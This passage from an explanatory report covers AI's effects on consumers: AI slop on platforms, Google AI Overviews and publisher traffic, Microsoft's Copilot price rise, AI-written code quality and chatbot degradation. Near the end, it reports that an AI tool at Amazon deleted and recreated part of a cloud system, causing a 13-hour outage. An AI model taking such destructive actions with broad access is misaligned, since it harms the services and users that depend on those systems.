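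Access to the tool made the median petition 54 words longer, an increase of 49%. Vocabulary became more varied, and the writing became more complex by about one and a half school grades. Petitions also became 23% more similar to one another. Independent raters thought petitions produced with access to AI were better written and more persuasive.

Yet they did no better with the public. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, though this could be due to chance. The plausible range is from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3, which rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

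Corpus and colleagues suggest that the tool may have improved the style but not the substance, that readers may have suspected AI, or that people may have done less to promote a petition they had hardly written. Petitions may also compete for the same signatures, so that if every petition becomes more persuasive, none gains an advantage. Good writing may also have stopped being a useful sign of effort. Before the tool, better-written petitions tended to do better, but afterwards this link weakened or reversed.

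About as many people wrote petitions on Change.org as before, and the site did not fill up with extra ones, presumably because nobody earns money from views there. This suggests that making content easier to produce floods a site mainly when people have something to gain from posting more.

### What people are shown

The most widely quoted counts of AI slop come from Kapwing, a company that sells AI video tools. It opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 Shorts (short vertical videos) it was shown were AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*. In a similar test on TikTok, 294 of 500 videos (59%) were classed as slop, according to Constantin's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (2026). In a separate sample of 10,742 TikTok videos in 20 categories, the share was highest for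 children's content, at 57%.

The counts show that slop is common in new users' feeds, but they don't estimate what most people watch. Each test used a single new account. Without a viewing history, a feed shows what is popular or plentiful, so someone who has watched for years may see far less slop, or more. The 500 videos are also not independent, because the feed responds to what the account has already watched. On YouTube, the first 16 Shorts contained no AI slop, and the share then rose. Kapwing's definition for TikTok also covered low-quality compilations with AI voiceovers, and people who judge by eye will miss the most convincing AI videos.

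They don't show that the videos AI replaced were better, either. One Pakistani channel in Kapwing's study posts AI-made scenes of catastrophic floods. Before the AI boom it covered similar subjects with real footage, which also drew millions of views.

A site can host many AI-generated posts that few people read. In October 2024, Wired reported that Pangram, which sells AI detection, had classed about 47% of a large sample of recent posts on the blogging site Medium as probably AI-generated. Medium's chief executive replied that most of these posts had few readers or none. Pangram has a commercial interest in such findings, and Medium depends on its reputation with readers, but both claims could be true.

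The contrast is clearest in music. The French streaming service Deezer said in April 2026 that AI-generated tracks made up more than 44% of its daily uploads but only 1–3% of streams (Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*). Deezer also classed about 85% of those streams as fraudulent, mostly because bots played the tracks to collect royalties. People listening to AI music therefore accounted for less than 0.5% of all streams. Across the whole catalogue, Deezer classed 8% of streams as fraudulent (Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*).

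Comparing uploads with streams makes AI music look slightly less popular than it is. Uploads are new tracks, while streams also include decades of old favourites, and most new human songs get few plays too. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. Even so, Deezer listeners today are much less likely to come across AI music than the upload figures suggest.

Listeners' stated interest in AI music also fell between May and November in a survey by the data company Luminate, described in Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). The fall was mainly because some people went from a positive view to a negative one. About a third were indifferent. As with other stated preferences, some respondents may enjoy AI songs without knowing they are AI-generated.

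### AI in newsrooms

News organisations automated some writing long before ChatGPT. In 2014 the Associated Press began using software to write company earnings stories, and went from about 300 a quarter to more than 3,000. The software filled in templates with figures from a database, so the stories were unlikely to contain invented facts.

Language models invent things. In January 2023 the technology site CNET corrected 41 of the 77 articles it had produced with an AI tool. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a supplement with a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books did not exist. A freelancer had used AI to compile the list for a company that supplied the supplement to several newspapers, and nobody had checked it.

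These cases don't show how often such problems occur. Researchers at the University of Maryland ran Pangram's AI-text detector on about 186,000 articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged about 9% as wholly or partly AI-written. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles, and only five disclosed the use of AI.

As with AI-written websites, the effect on readers depends on what the AI text replaced. A small local paper might use AI to write up a council meeting it could not otherwise have covered, or to replace a reporter who would have noticed something odd there. Many reporters had already gone by the time ChatGPT was released in 2022, mainly because newspapers had lost advertising and readers to the internet. According to the Pew Research Center, American newspapers employed about 71,000 newsroom staff in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020.

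### What platforms have done about slop

Amazon requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text, but doesn't tell shoppers. It also limits each author to ten new books a week, according to Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, who mentions a man with 445 ChatGPT-written books on sale. That allows 520 books a year, while even the most prolific authors in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample mostly published dozens, so the limit affects very few people. Amazon first introduced a cap, of three books a day, in September 2023, and monthly releases have roughly doubled since.

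Deezer has gone further by labelling AI tracks, leaving them out of recommendations and editorial playlists (AlternativeTo's *Deezer says 44% of daily uploads are AI-generated*), and paying nothing for fraudulent streams. AI uploads still rose from about 60,000 a day in January 2026 to nearly 75,000 in April, so these rules have not deterred uploaders. Uploading costs them very little, and they can send the same track to other services that may pay. But the AI share of streams stayed at 1–3%, as one would expect if demotion protects listeners. Without figures from a similar service that recommends AI tracks freely, nobody can say how much of this low share is due to the rules and how much to the music itself.

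The big video platforms have been more cautious. YouTube reworded its payment rules in July 2025 to make clear that mass-produced, repetitive videos don't qualify, but it doesn't penalise the use of AI itself. A spokesperson said it wanted to offer "high-quality content, regardless of how it was made". Kapwing estimated that the ten highest-earning slop channels took in $33.6 million a year. In November 2025, TikTok announced a slider that lets people ask for less AI-made video. The slider doesn't help a new user who hasn't found it, such as Kapwing's test account.

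Labels would probably reduce demand in some markets, as they did for AI-made ads. In the stock-image market, labelled AI pictures sold well, but Goldberg and Lam could not test the labels' effect because every AI picture had one. They think labels may help human and AI work coexist and prevent a market for lemons. Labels do little to reduce congestion unless people can use them to filter search results.

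Zhang and Zhang propose a tax on each AI-generated item, equal to the congestion it causes. A platform could get a similar effect with a small upload fee. If Amazon charged $10 per book, someone who uploads 500 books a year hoping to earn $5 from each would stop, while a novelist who spends a year on one book would hardly notice. A flat fee would not require Amazon to detect AI, but it would keep out some useful books with very few buyers.

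## AI summaries in search and the sites they draw on

An AI search summary competes for visitors with the sites it draws on. Someone who asks Google how long to boil an egg can read the answer above the results and leave without visiting any of the sites that supplied it. Researchers can already test whether summaries give searchers better answers, but it may take years to find out whether people will keep writing the pages that Google summarises.

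### How Google makes a summary

Google has two kinds of AI answer. AI Overviews are short summaries that appear above the usual links for some searches. They reached all American users in May 2024 and six more countries, including Britain and India, that August. AI Mode replaces the page of links with a chatbot that can answer follow-up questions. Google began rolling it out to Americans in May 2025 and launched it worldwide that August.

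Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, describe how an Overview comes about. Google's software first decides whether to show one. It then finds relevant pages and passes them to a version of Gemini, which writes an answer and links to its sources. Because the model works from pages it has just retrieved, it should invent less than a chatbot that relies on its training. But errors can still enter at three points:

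- In retrieval, the software may pick pages that are wrong, out of date or in conflict. The sources for one Overview gave different release years for the film *Good Grief*.
- In reading, the model may misunderstand a page. One Overview said the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, but its source said the craft would only loop around it.
- In attribution, the model may link to pages that don't contain the claim. One Overview said that AXS was selling tickets for the Coachella festival, which none of its sources mentioned.

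A model can also credit a statement to the wrong person. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that such errors accounted for 57.9% of the sentences that contradicted the original article. The model typically merged "A said X" and "B said Y" into a claim that A and B both said X and Y.

Overviews cite reasonably credible sites. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, their sources averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. But the first link, which people click most, scored slightly higher than the Overviews' sources. An Overview therefore probably draws on sites about as credible as the one the searcher would otherwise have read.

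### How accurate the answers are

The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times* on 4,326 short factual questions from a standard benchmark, SimpleQA. According to The Decoder, 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported by the linked pages therefore fell from about 54% to 40%.

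Google said the study had "serious holes". OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that were hard for its earlier models, so Overviews may make fewer mistakes on everyday searches.

Xu and his co-authors checked Overviews against their cited sources rather than against known correct answers. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims, and used a language model to compare each claim with the cited pages. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. Most of these did not appear in any cited page, but a cited page contradicted 2.7% of all claims. When people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, they agreed with 98.

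An unsupported claim may still be true. The researchers could not read posts on social media, and live figures such as temperatures had sometimes changed before they saved the page. If the unread posts supported every claim they could have supported, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%. Without that adjustment, 42% of Overviews had support for every claim. This is consistent with Oumi's results, because an answer with a dozen claims has a dozen chances to include an unsupported one.

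Health had the highest share of supported claims among the 19 topics, at 94.8%. But *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit of 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care, compared Overviews with featured snippets, which are passages that Google copies from a single page. When both appeared on the same results page, they were inconsistent in 33% of cases. This figure doesn't show which of them was wrong.

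None of these tests measured how often people would have found the right answer from ordinary links, so they can't show whether Overviews have made searchers better or worse informed.

### Whether searchers are better off

The obvious benefit of a summary is speed. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to a results page with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to one without. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an Overview and 15% of visits without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only about 1% of visits. Many may have left because they had their answer. But Overviews appear more often for some kinds of question, and the analysis adjusted for query length and form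 but could not rule out other differences.

Search engineers call a successful search without a click "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) reports one trial of a new ranking in which clicks improved but predicted good abandonment fell, and another in which the opposite happened. So a fall in clicks is bad for publishers, but it is weak evidence of whether searchers found what they wanted.

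The best evidence on searchers comes from Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), which reports an experiment in early 2026 with 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a computer. Participants installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. More than 95% of people in this group and the control group either noticed no change or weren't sure.

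Removing the Overviews made no measurable difference to how people rated Google. The groups with and without Overviews both gave it an average of 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5 for ease of finding information, quality of information and overall satisfaction. They also made about the same number of searches.

This is good evidence that Overviews don't greatly improve people's experience of search, but a small saving of time could easily go unnoticed. The average person in the control group made 98 searches, and about 42% of searches triggered an Overview. If each Overview saved 20 seconds, that person would have saved about 14 minutes over the fortnight, but might not have thought any better of Google. People also didn't rate Google higher when the extension kept them from seeing the Overviews' mistakes, though they may not have noticed the mistakes either.

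A third group got AI Mode for every search. Many dropped out or installed software to bypass it, and those who stayed gave average ratings of only 2.9 to 3.2. But AI Mode is a poor tool for reaching a bank's website, and people who choose it for a complicated question may like it much more.

### What publishers have lost

The same experiment measured how many clicks other websites lost. When a search triggered an Overview, people who saw it made an average of 0.38 clicks on ordinary results and other outside links, compared with 0.61 when the extension hid it, a fall of 38%. Clicks on ads did not change noticeably. In Agarwal and Sen's later analysis, the fall was 39.8%. They also found that visitors who clicked through stayed no longer and were no less likely to leave at once, which contradicts Google's claim that Overviews send sites better visitors.

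Most searches did not trigger an Overview. Across all searches, people made 0.52 clicks per search with Overviews and 0.64 without, so Overviews reduced Google's clicks to other websites by about 19%. The loss will grow if Google shows Overviews more often. In AI Mode, people made 0.36 clicks per search, though that figure comes from those who kept using it.

Xu and colleagues cite a study that found that AI Overviews reduced visits to English Wikipedia articles by 15%, and a survey of large publishers whose traffic from Google had fallen by a median of 10% from a year earlier. The travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic. Oumi mentions a study that found visits to media sites fell by more than half between early 2024 and early 2026.

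Overviews probably don't explain the largest losses by themselves. At the average rate in the experiment, even a site that got all its visitors from searches with Overviews would lose only about 40% of them. A 90% fall suggests other causes as well, such as a lower search ranking or readers moving to chatbots, unless Overviews hurt that kind of site far more than most.

### Reddit's gain and how it shrank

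*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found the opposite effect on Reddit. Google includes both general and adult Reddit communities in its ordinary results, but does not allow AI Overviews to cite adult content. The study therefore used a difference-in-differences design to compare 70,683 general communities with 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025. It set the starting date at 15 August 2024, when Overviews expanded beyond the United States.

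General communities gained an average of 12.6 comments a day relative to adult communities, a rise of 12.0%. The number of people commenting each day rose by 12.4%, so the extra comments came mainly from additional people. Comments rose by 10% in the largest quarter of communities and by 56% in the second-smallest quarter, perhaps because Overviews led people to communities they would not have found otherwise. Overviews had no clear effect on the number of new posts.

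The researchers then had a language model sort the communities into two types. In fact-based communities, such as those for sports scores, a reader gets most of the value from the posts alone. In experience-based ones, such as those for relationship advice, the discussion matters more. They expected a summary to replace a visit to the first type but advertise the second. They also extended the data to December 2025 to see what happened after the worldwide launch of AI Mode. Adding up their estimates gives these gains over adult communities:

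| Daily gain per community | Before AI Mode | After AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, fact-based | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Comments, experience-based | 17.2 | 4.6 |
| Commenters, fact-based | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Commenters, experience-based | 9.8 | 4.4 |

Experience-based communities lost nearly three-quarters of their gain in comments, which erased their advantage over fact-based communities. By November, the overall gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zhang and colleagues think AI Mode can give people enough detail and discussion that they no longer need to visit Reddit.

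The timing only partly supports this. The gain held steady until July and fell after the August launch, but Americans had been getting AI Mode since May. Another change in late summer could have contributed.

### Are adult communities a fair comparison?

Adult communities share Reddit's design and its technical problems, and the rule against citing them appears to work. When the researchers typed 1,000 post titles into Google by hand, they got 475 Overviews, none of which cited adult content.

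However, 190 of those Overviews appeared for titles from adult communities and cited only general sources. Overviews may therefore have drawn some searchers away from adult communities, which would make those communities a poor guide to what would have happened without AI. Comments in general communities rose from 105.4 to 114.5 a day, while those in adult communities fell from 32.3 to 28.8. That fall accounts for more than a quarter of the estimated gain of 12.6 comments a day. If the fall was unrelated to general communities, their gain was about 9.2 comments a day, or 8.7%.

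The estimated gain also depends on whether changes are measured in number of comments or in percentages, because general communities started out more than three times as busy. Adult communities lost 10.7% of their comments. If general communities would have lost the same percentage without Overviews, the gain was about 20 comments instead of 12.6.

Events that affected only general communities are a more serious problem. The study period includes the November 2024 US presidential election, and the estimated effect peaked the following February, soon after the new president took office. People presumably argued about politics mostly in general communities. Leaving out February reduces the estimated rise in comments only to 11.2%, but the surrounding months were also politically eventful.

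Google also changed its ordinary search ranking on the day the study uses as its starting point, according to *What to know about our August 2024 core update* (2024). If this change favoured general communities over adult ones, Zhang and colleagues would have attributed its effect to Overviews. They checked an earlier ranking change, from March 2024, and found no such divergence, which is somewhat reassuring. But the result for comments is fragile, because their sensitivity test shows it would stop being statistically significant if the two groups' trends had diverged after August, for unrelated reasons, by more than about 30% of the largest divergence before then.

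Overviews therefore plausibly helped Reddit, but the 12% figure is uncertain. The number of comments also doesn't show how many people visited, because most people who read a discussion never join in.

### Will people keep writing the pages?

Many publishers fear that free summaries will eventually destroy their own sources by reducing visits, and with them the income that pays for good pages. Suppose a guide to repairing bicycles costs $400 to write and would attract 50,000 visits from Google, each worth 1 cent in advertising. It would earn $500, so it is worth writing. If it lost 19% of its visits, it would earn $405 and barely break even. If every search that leads to it triggered an Overview and it lost 38%, it would earn $310 and would not be worth writing.

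At least half of the pages that Overviews cite carry advertising, so the second step is realistic for many of them. The third step has less evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of the programming site Stack Overflow, where new questions fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. This shows that AI can reduce what people write, although a chatbot may have already answered some of the missing questions well.

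Xu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which Overviews have to rely more on social media posts and so become less faithful to their sources. This fits poorly with their own finding that a source's credibility had little to do with how faithfully the Overview reported it. Worse sources would still make answers worse, but mainly because the model would faithfully repeat bad information.

One reply to the publishers is that summaries may create new demand. When Google News closed in Spain in 2014, people read about 20% less news overall, so the service had been adding to publishers' readership, although they had accused it of taking their readers. Reddit's gain also supports this reply. But Google News showed only a headline and a sentence or two, whereas an Overview often answers the whole question. Agarwal and Sen also found no increase in searches to make up for the lost clicks.

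Publishers can also build a direct audience through subscriptions, newsletters and their own AI tools. In late 2024, *The Washington Post* tested AI answers in its site search on 37,561 readers, with each answer citing up to five of the paper's own articles. According to *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), the answers spread readers' attention across more varied news. A famous newspaper can build a direct audience more easily than a new blog, which needs search engines to bring it its first readers.

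Under licensing deals, AI companies would pay publishers directly. Google signed one with Reddit in February 2024. Agarwal and Sen point out that small publishers have little bargaining power, and that a fee doesn't replace the subscribers a site might have gained from visits. Google has a reason to pay, since it handles most of the world's searches and would suffer if good sources disappeared. But rival AI companies would also benefit from those sources, so Google may still pay too little.

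Publishers would have more bargaining power if they could withhold their pages from Google's AI products. An American judge declined to let them do so in September 2025, because no publisher had testified about the harm. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, argues that Agarwal and Sen's experiment now supplies the evidence, and that regulators in the EU, Britain, Brazil and India should use it. Google plans to test new controls for publishers in Britain before offering them elsewhere, according to Stronach, in *Study*. But a publisher that opts out alone gains little, because Google can summarise another site's page and the searcher still has no need to click.

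Changing the layout might do more. In the experiment, Overviews at the top of the page cut clicks by nearly half, while those further down had no detectable effect. The two kinds appeared for different searches, so position may not fully explain the difference. Google could test this by randomly moving some Overviews down the page and measuring clicks and how long people take to find what they need.

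## AI features and AI-written code in consumer software

Google shows AI Overviews to people who never asked for them, and many other companies have added AI to their products in the same way. Users of everyday software complain that companies add AI features nobody requested, that they raise prices to pay for them, and that AI-written code makes the software less reliable. Each complaint can be true without the others. For example, a word processor may have a useless AI button or cost too much and still run reliably.

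### Why companies bundle AI

Suppose three people each pay $109 a year for office software worth $170 to them. An AI assistant would be worth $60 a year to one of them, $20 to another and nothing to the third. The table shows how much each person gains or loses under different ways of selling the assistant, ignoring the cost of running it.

| How the company sells the assistant | Values it at $60 | Values it at $20 | Values it at $0 | Extra revenue |
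|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, for $50 | +$10 | $0 | $0 | $50 |
| To everyone, for $10 more | +$50 | +$10 | −$10 | $30 |
| To everyone, for $50 more | +$10 | −$30 | −$50 | $150 |

Bundling can benefit users. As a group, these three users do best when everyone gets the assistant for $10 more. But the company earns most by charging everyone $50 more, and nobody leaves, because the programs alone are worth more than the new price of $159 to each of them. The company could have charged $159 without adding any AI, so the assistant mainly serves to justify the increase.

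If the company also offers the old plan at the old price, two of the three will switch to it, and the extra revenue falls from $150 to $50. The company therefore has a reason to make the old plan hard to find. Each use of the assistant costs the company money, as with a chatbot subscription, so the company profits most from subscribers who pay for the assistant but don't use it.

Adoption targets can work against that last incentive. A manager whose bonus depends on how many people use the assistant each month gains 2 million "users" from a pop-up button that 2% of 100 million customers press by mistake. The company may still want high usage to impress investors or to get people into the habit of using its AI before a rival's. The count doesn't show whether the feature helped anyone.

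### Microsoft's Copilot price rise in Australia

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the home versions of Microsoft 365 in Australia, a subscription that includes Word, Excel and online storage. It raised the annual price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159, and that of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Existing subscribers would pay the new price from their next renewal.

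A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Microsoft to court. The ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025) sets out its case, which concerns a blog post and two emails. Microsoft sent the first email to about 2.7 million subscribers whose plans renewed automatically, and the second a week before each renewal. According to the ACCC, these messages gave people a choice between paying more for a plan with Copilot and cancelling. None of the messages mentioned Microsoft's "Classic" plans, which kept the old features and price without Copilot.

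According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, subscribers could find the Classic plans only by clicking "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the plans to increase the use of Copilot, knowing that many consumers were sceptical about it. The regulator also argues that people would not cancel lightly, because there are few substitutes for the whole package.

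If all 2.7 million people had renewed at the new prices, they would have paid A$108–162 million more a year, depending on their plans. The ACCC alleges a smaller loss, covering only those who would have chosen Classic if they had known about it. If that was one in ten, they lost about A$11–16 million a year. The maximum penalty for each breach is at least A$50 million and can be three times the benefit to the company, so a large penalty could make the tactic unprofitable.

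Microsoft (2025) apologised on 6 November, saying it "fell short of our standards". It offered to refund the price difference to subscribers who switched to Classic by the end of the year, though glitches disrupted the offer, according to Willing (2025), in *Microsoft’s Refund Glitch Deepens Customer Trust Challenge Amid Australian Legal Action*. *Hidden Choices* (2025), by the law firm Maddocks, notes that the offer was not part of a settlement and that the ACCC continued to seek penalties.

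Microsoft has since filed a defence, which Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) summarises. Microsoft admits that the emails and blog post left out the Classic plans. It argues that Classic was a "retention offer" for people about to leave, that subscribers expect software to keep changing, and that a later blog post, in January 2025, mentioned the plans. It also says these were its first Australian price rises for the product in about a decade, apart from currency adjustments. Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty with its main arguments, because a message that sets out people's choices can mislead them by leaving out a cheaper one. The court had not ruled when Maddocks published its analysis in July 2026.

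Given the price history, Microsoft might eventually have raised its prices anyway, so it is harder to blame the whole increase on AI. But the company was willing to keep selling the old package at the old price to people who tried to leave, as one would expect if it charges more to customers who are less likely to go.

Two European regulators are also investigating. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) is concerned that Microsoft moved people to the more expensive plan by default. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened its case on 27 July and has made no finding (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026). In Britain, the Personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without it (The Next Web, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, 2026).

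### Whether people want the features

Copilot may add very little for people who already have a free chatbot, as most of the American chatbot users in the survey described earlier do. The median user would have wanted about $11 to give up all AI tools for a month, while the Australian price increase on an annual Personal plan was about A$4 a month. This suggests that many people should find Copilot worth the money, but the $11 is for all AI tools, and Copilot is worth to most of these users only what it adds to a free chatbot, such as being able to work directly on a Word document.

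Survey results are less favourable for built-in AI features than for chatbots. In late 2024, the phone resale site SellCell surveyed more than 2,000 people with AI-equipped phones. It reported that 73% of the iPhone users and 87% of the Samsung users thought the AI features added little or no value. The features were new at the time and have improved since. SellCell's respondents may also not be typical, and the company benefits from publicity.

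Businesses' purchases are better evidence, because Microsoft sells Copilot to them as a separate extra. In January 2026 it reported 15 million paid Copilot seats among about 450 million business subscriptions, or roughly 3%. Copilot normally cost $30 a month per person, so some firms will have rejected the price rather than the product.

Companies have sometimes withdrawn or scaled back AI features. Apple suspended AI summaries of news notifications in January 2025, after BBC readers received one falsely saying that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murder, had shot himself. It later brought the summaries back with a warning. Microsoft delayed Recall, which regularly takes screenshots that users can search, after security researchers objected. When Recall came out in April 2025, it was off by default. In February 2026, Mozilla instead gave users of its Firefox browser a single switch to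 turn off all its generative AI features. These cases show that companies respond to bad publicity, but a feature that is merely useless may never attract enough bad publicity to make a company change it.

### Warnings and complexity in AI-assisted projects

Much of the research on AI coding tools measures how fast programmers work. Studies of the code itself are more relevant here, because users can't tell from a programmer's speed whether an app will crash.

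*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used the same difference-in-differences approach to study agents, which can write a whole feature with little supervision. Both teams used software that reads code without running it, warns about suspicious patterns and scores the code's complexity, meaning how hard it is to follow.

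| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI tool | Agents, after an earlier AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | +29% | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Larger programs have more warnings. If a program grows from 10,000 lines to 13,000 and its warnings rise from 100 to 130, the rate per line hasn't changed. When He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor's effect on warnings disappeared, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. Most of the deterioration therefore seems to come from writing more code rather than worse code. Users may still suffer, because they are affected by the total number of faults in a program, not the rate per line.

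In the projects that had already used AI tools, complexity rose by 43% although programmers added no more code than before, so size seems a poor explanation for the rise. But complexity in those projects was already unusually high two months before they adopted agents. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such early differences weaken the comparison.

None of these measures counts failures that a user would notice. The Cursor projects were also mostly small, with a median of three contributors, so the results may not apply to a bank's app or to Windows, because a large company may have more people to review the code.

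### Bugs and rework

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) examined 302,600 AI-written changes to open-source projects and found 484,366 problems. Of these, 89.3% were "code smells", untidy patterns that make later work harder but don't necessarily cause faults. The other 52,000 or so were possible errors and security flaws, roughly one for every six changes. The totals don't show how many problems human programmers would have introduced doing the same work.

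Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the contents of working functions from real programs and had an AI agent rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the same tests of existing behaviour as the human original. To compare the two versions, they then had an agent fix a bug or add a feature, starting from either the human code or the AI code.

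The agents did worse with the AI code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and test set, and the largest drop in the share of tasks solved was 13.1 percentage points. Success fell by an average of about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for reorganising code. The failures were more closely linked to small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which the original tests had missed. The code's complexity did not explain the failures well.

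The results support the worry that AI code can pass its tests and still cause trouble later. However, the tests for the later tasks came from projects built on the human code, which may have given that code an advantage. No human programmers attempted the later tasks. The four models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and companies have since released stronger ones.

Code quality also varies with the agent and how developers use it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that, on several measures, quality and maintenance differed more among agents than between agents and people. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found a smaller loss of quality in projects that kept written instructions for agents with their code. The instructions may not be the cause, since careful teams may be more likely to write them.

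Companies that sell programming tools have published some of the most quoted figures on AI-written code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, reported in December 2025 that AI-assisted changes had about 1.7 times as many problems as human ones. GitClear, which sells code analysis, has reported that programmers are rewriting a growing share of new code within two weeks. Both have an interest in persuading customers that their code needs checking. Google, which sells AI coding tools, has less reason to exaggerate their faults. Its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers linked AI use to less stable software releases, though it relied on workers' own reports.

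Evidence about outages is mostly anecdotal. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an AI tool at Amazon had interrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours by deleting and recreating part of the system. Amazon blamed an employee who had more access than intended. Both explanations could be correct, since broad permissions let an agent do more damage. A September 2026 research plan, *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, describes the long-term effect of coding agents on software quality as "largely unexplored".

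### AI that finds flaws and proves code correct

AI can also make software more reliable. In August 2025, in the final of a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Attackers can use similar tools, so users benefit if developers find and fix such flaws first.

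Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. Testing can rarely do this. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Claude had to fix bugs in some of them first (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). One set of proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on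 any input up to a set size.

Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells AI coding tools, but a computer can check the proofs independently. A proof that an app can't have a memory error doesn't show that the app calculates a bill correctly or that its menus make sense. Consumers will benefit most where many products share a library, because one proof or repair can improve them all.

### Do AI services quietly get worse?

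A company can make a chatbot cheaper to run by using a smaller model, sending easy questions to a weaker one, or limiting how long the model runs for each answer. Subscribers can't see most of these changes, though they can see usage caps, which also give them less for the same fee. Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude in July 2025, saying they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. In June 2025, Cursor changed what its $20 plan included, then apologised for explaining the change badly and refunded unexpected charges.

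Providers have also admitted to drops in quality, though not to causing them on purpose. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began switching automatically between faster and more capable models. Sam Altman said the next day that this system had broken, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three technical faults had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. At its worst, one fault sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, but outsiders cannot check this.

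Repeated tests can show that a service has changed, but the results are easy to misread. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The earlier version nearly always answered "prime" and the later one nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was working out whether the numbers were prime. The model's behaviour had changed, but the test didn't show that it had become less capable.

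When the original model is public, researchers can compare a paid service with it. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for companies that run Meta's Llama models for software developers. In 11 of 31 cases, the answers differed statistically from those of the model Meta had released. The results show that customers don't always get exactly the model they think they are paying for, though different answers aren't necessarily worse and these services were not consumer chatbots. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same test on ChatGPT's main models, because the company keeps them private.

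Users' impressions are weak evidence that a chatbot has got worse, because its answers vary by chance. Suppose a million people each give a chatbot ten tasks a day, and it succeeds at 80% of them. Each day, about 33,000 people will see it fail at least half their tasks, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Those people are the most likely to complain online, and others who read the complaints may start noticing failures too. Users also give a chatbot harder tasks as they learn to trust it, and their expectations rise.

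A real decline can be too small for any one user to notice. A tester would need to try about 1,100 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 75%. Complaints can still be a useful reason to investigate. Users noticed Claude's problems in 2025 before Anthropic had identified the causes, and the company admitted that its own tests had failed to capture what users were reporting.
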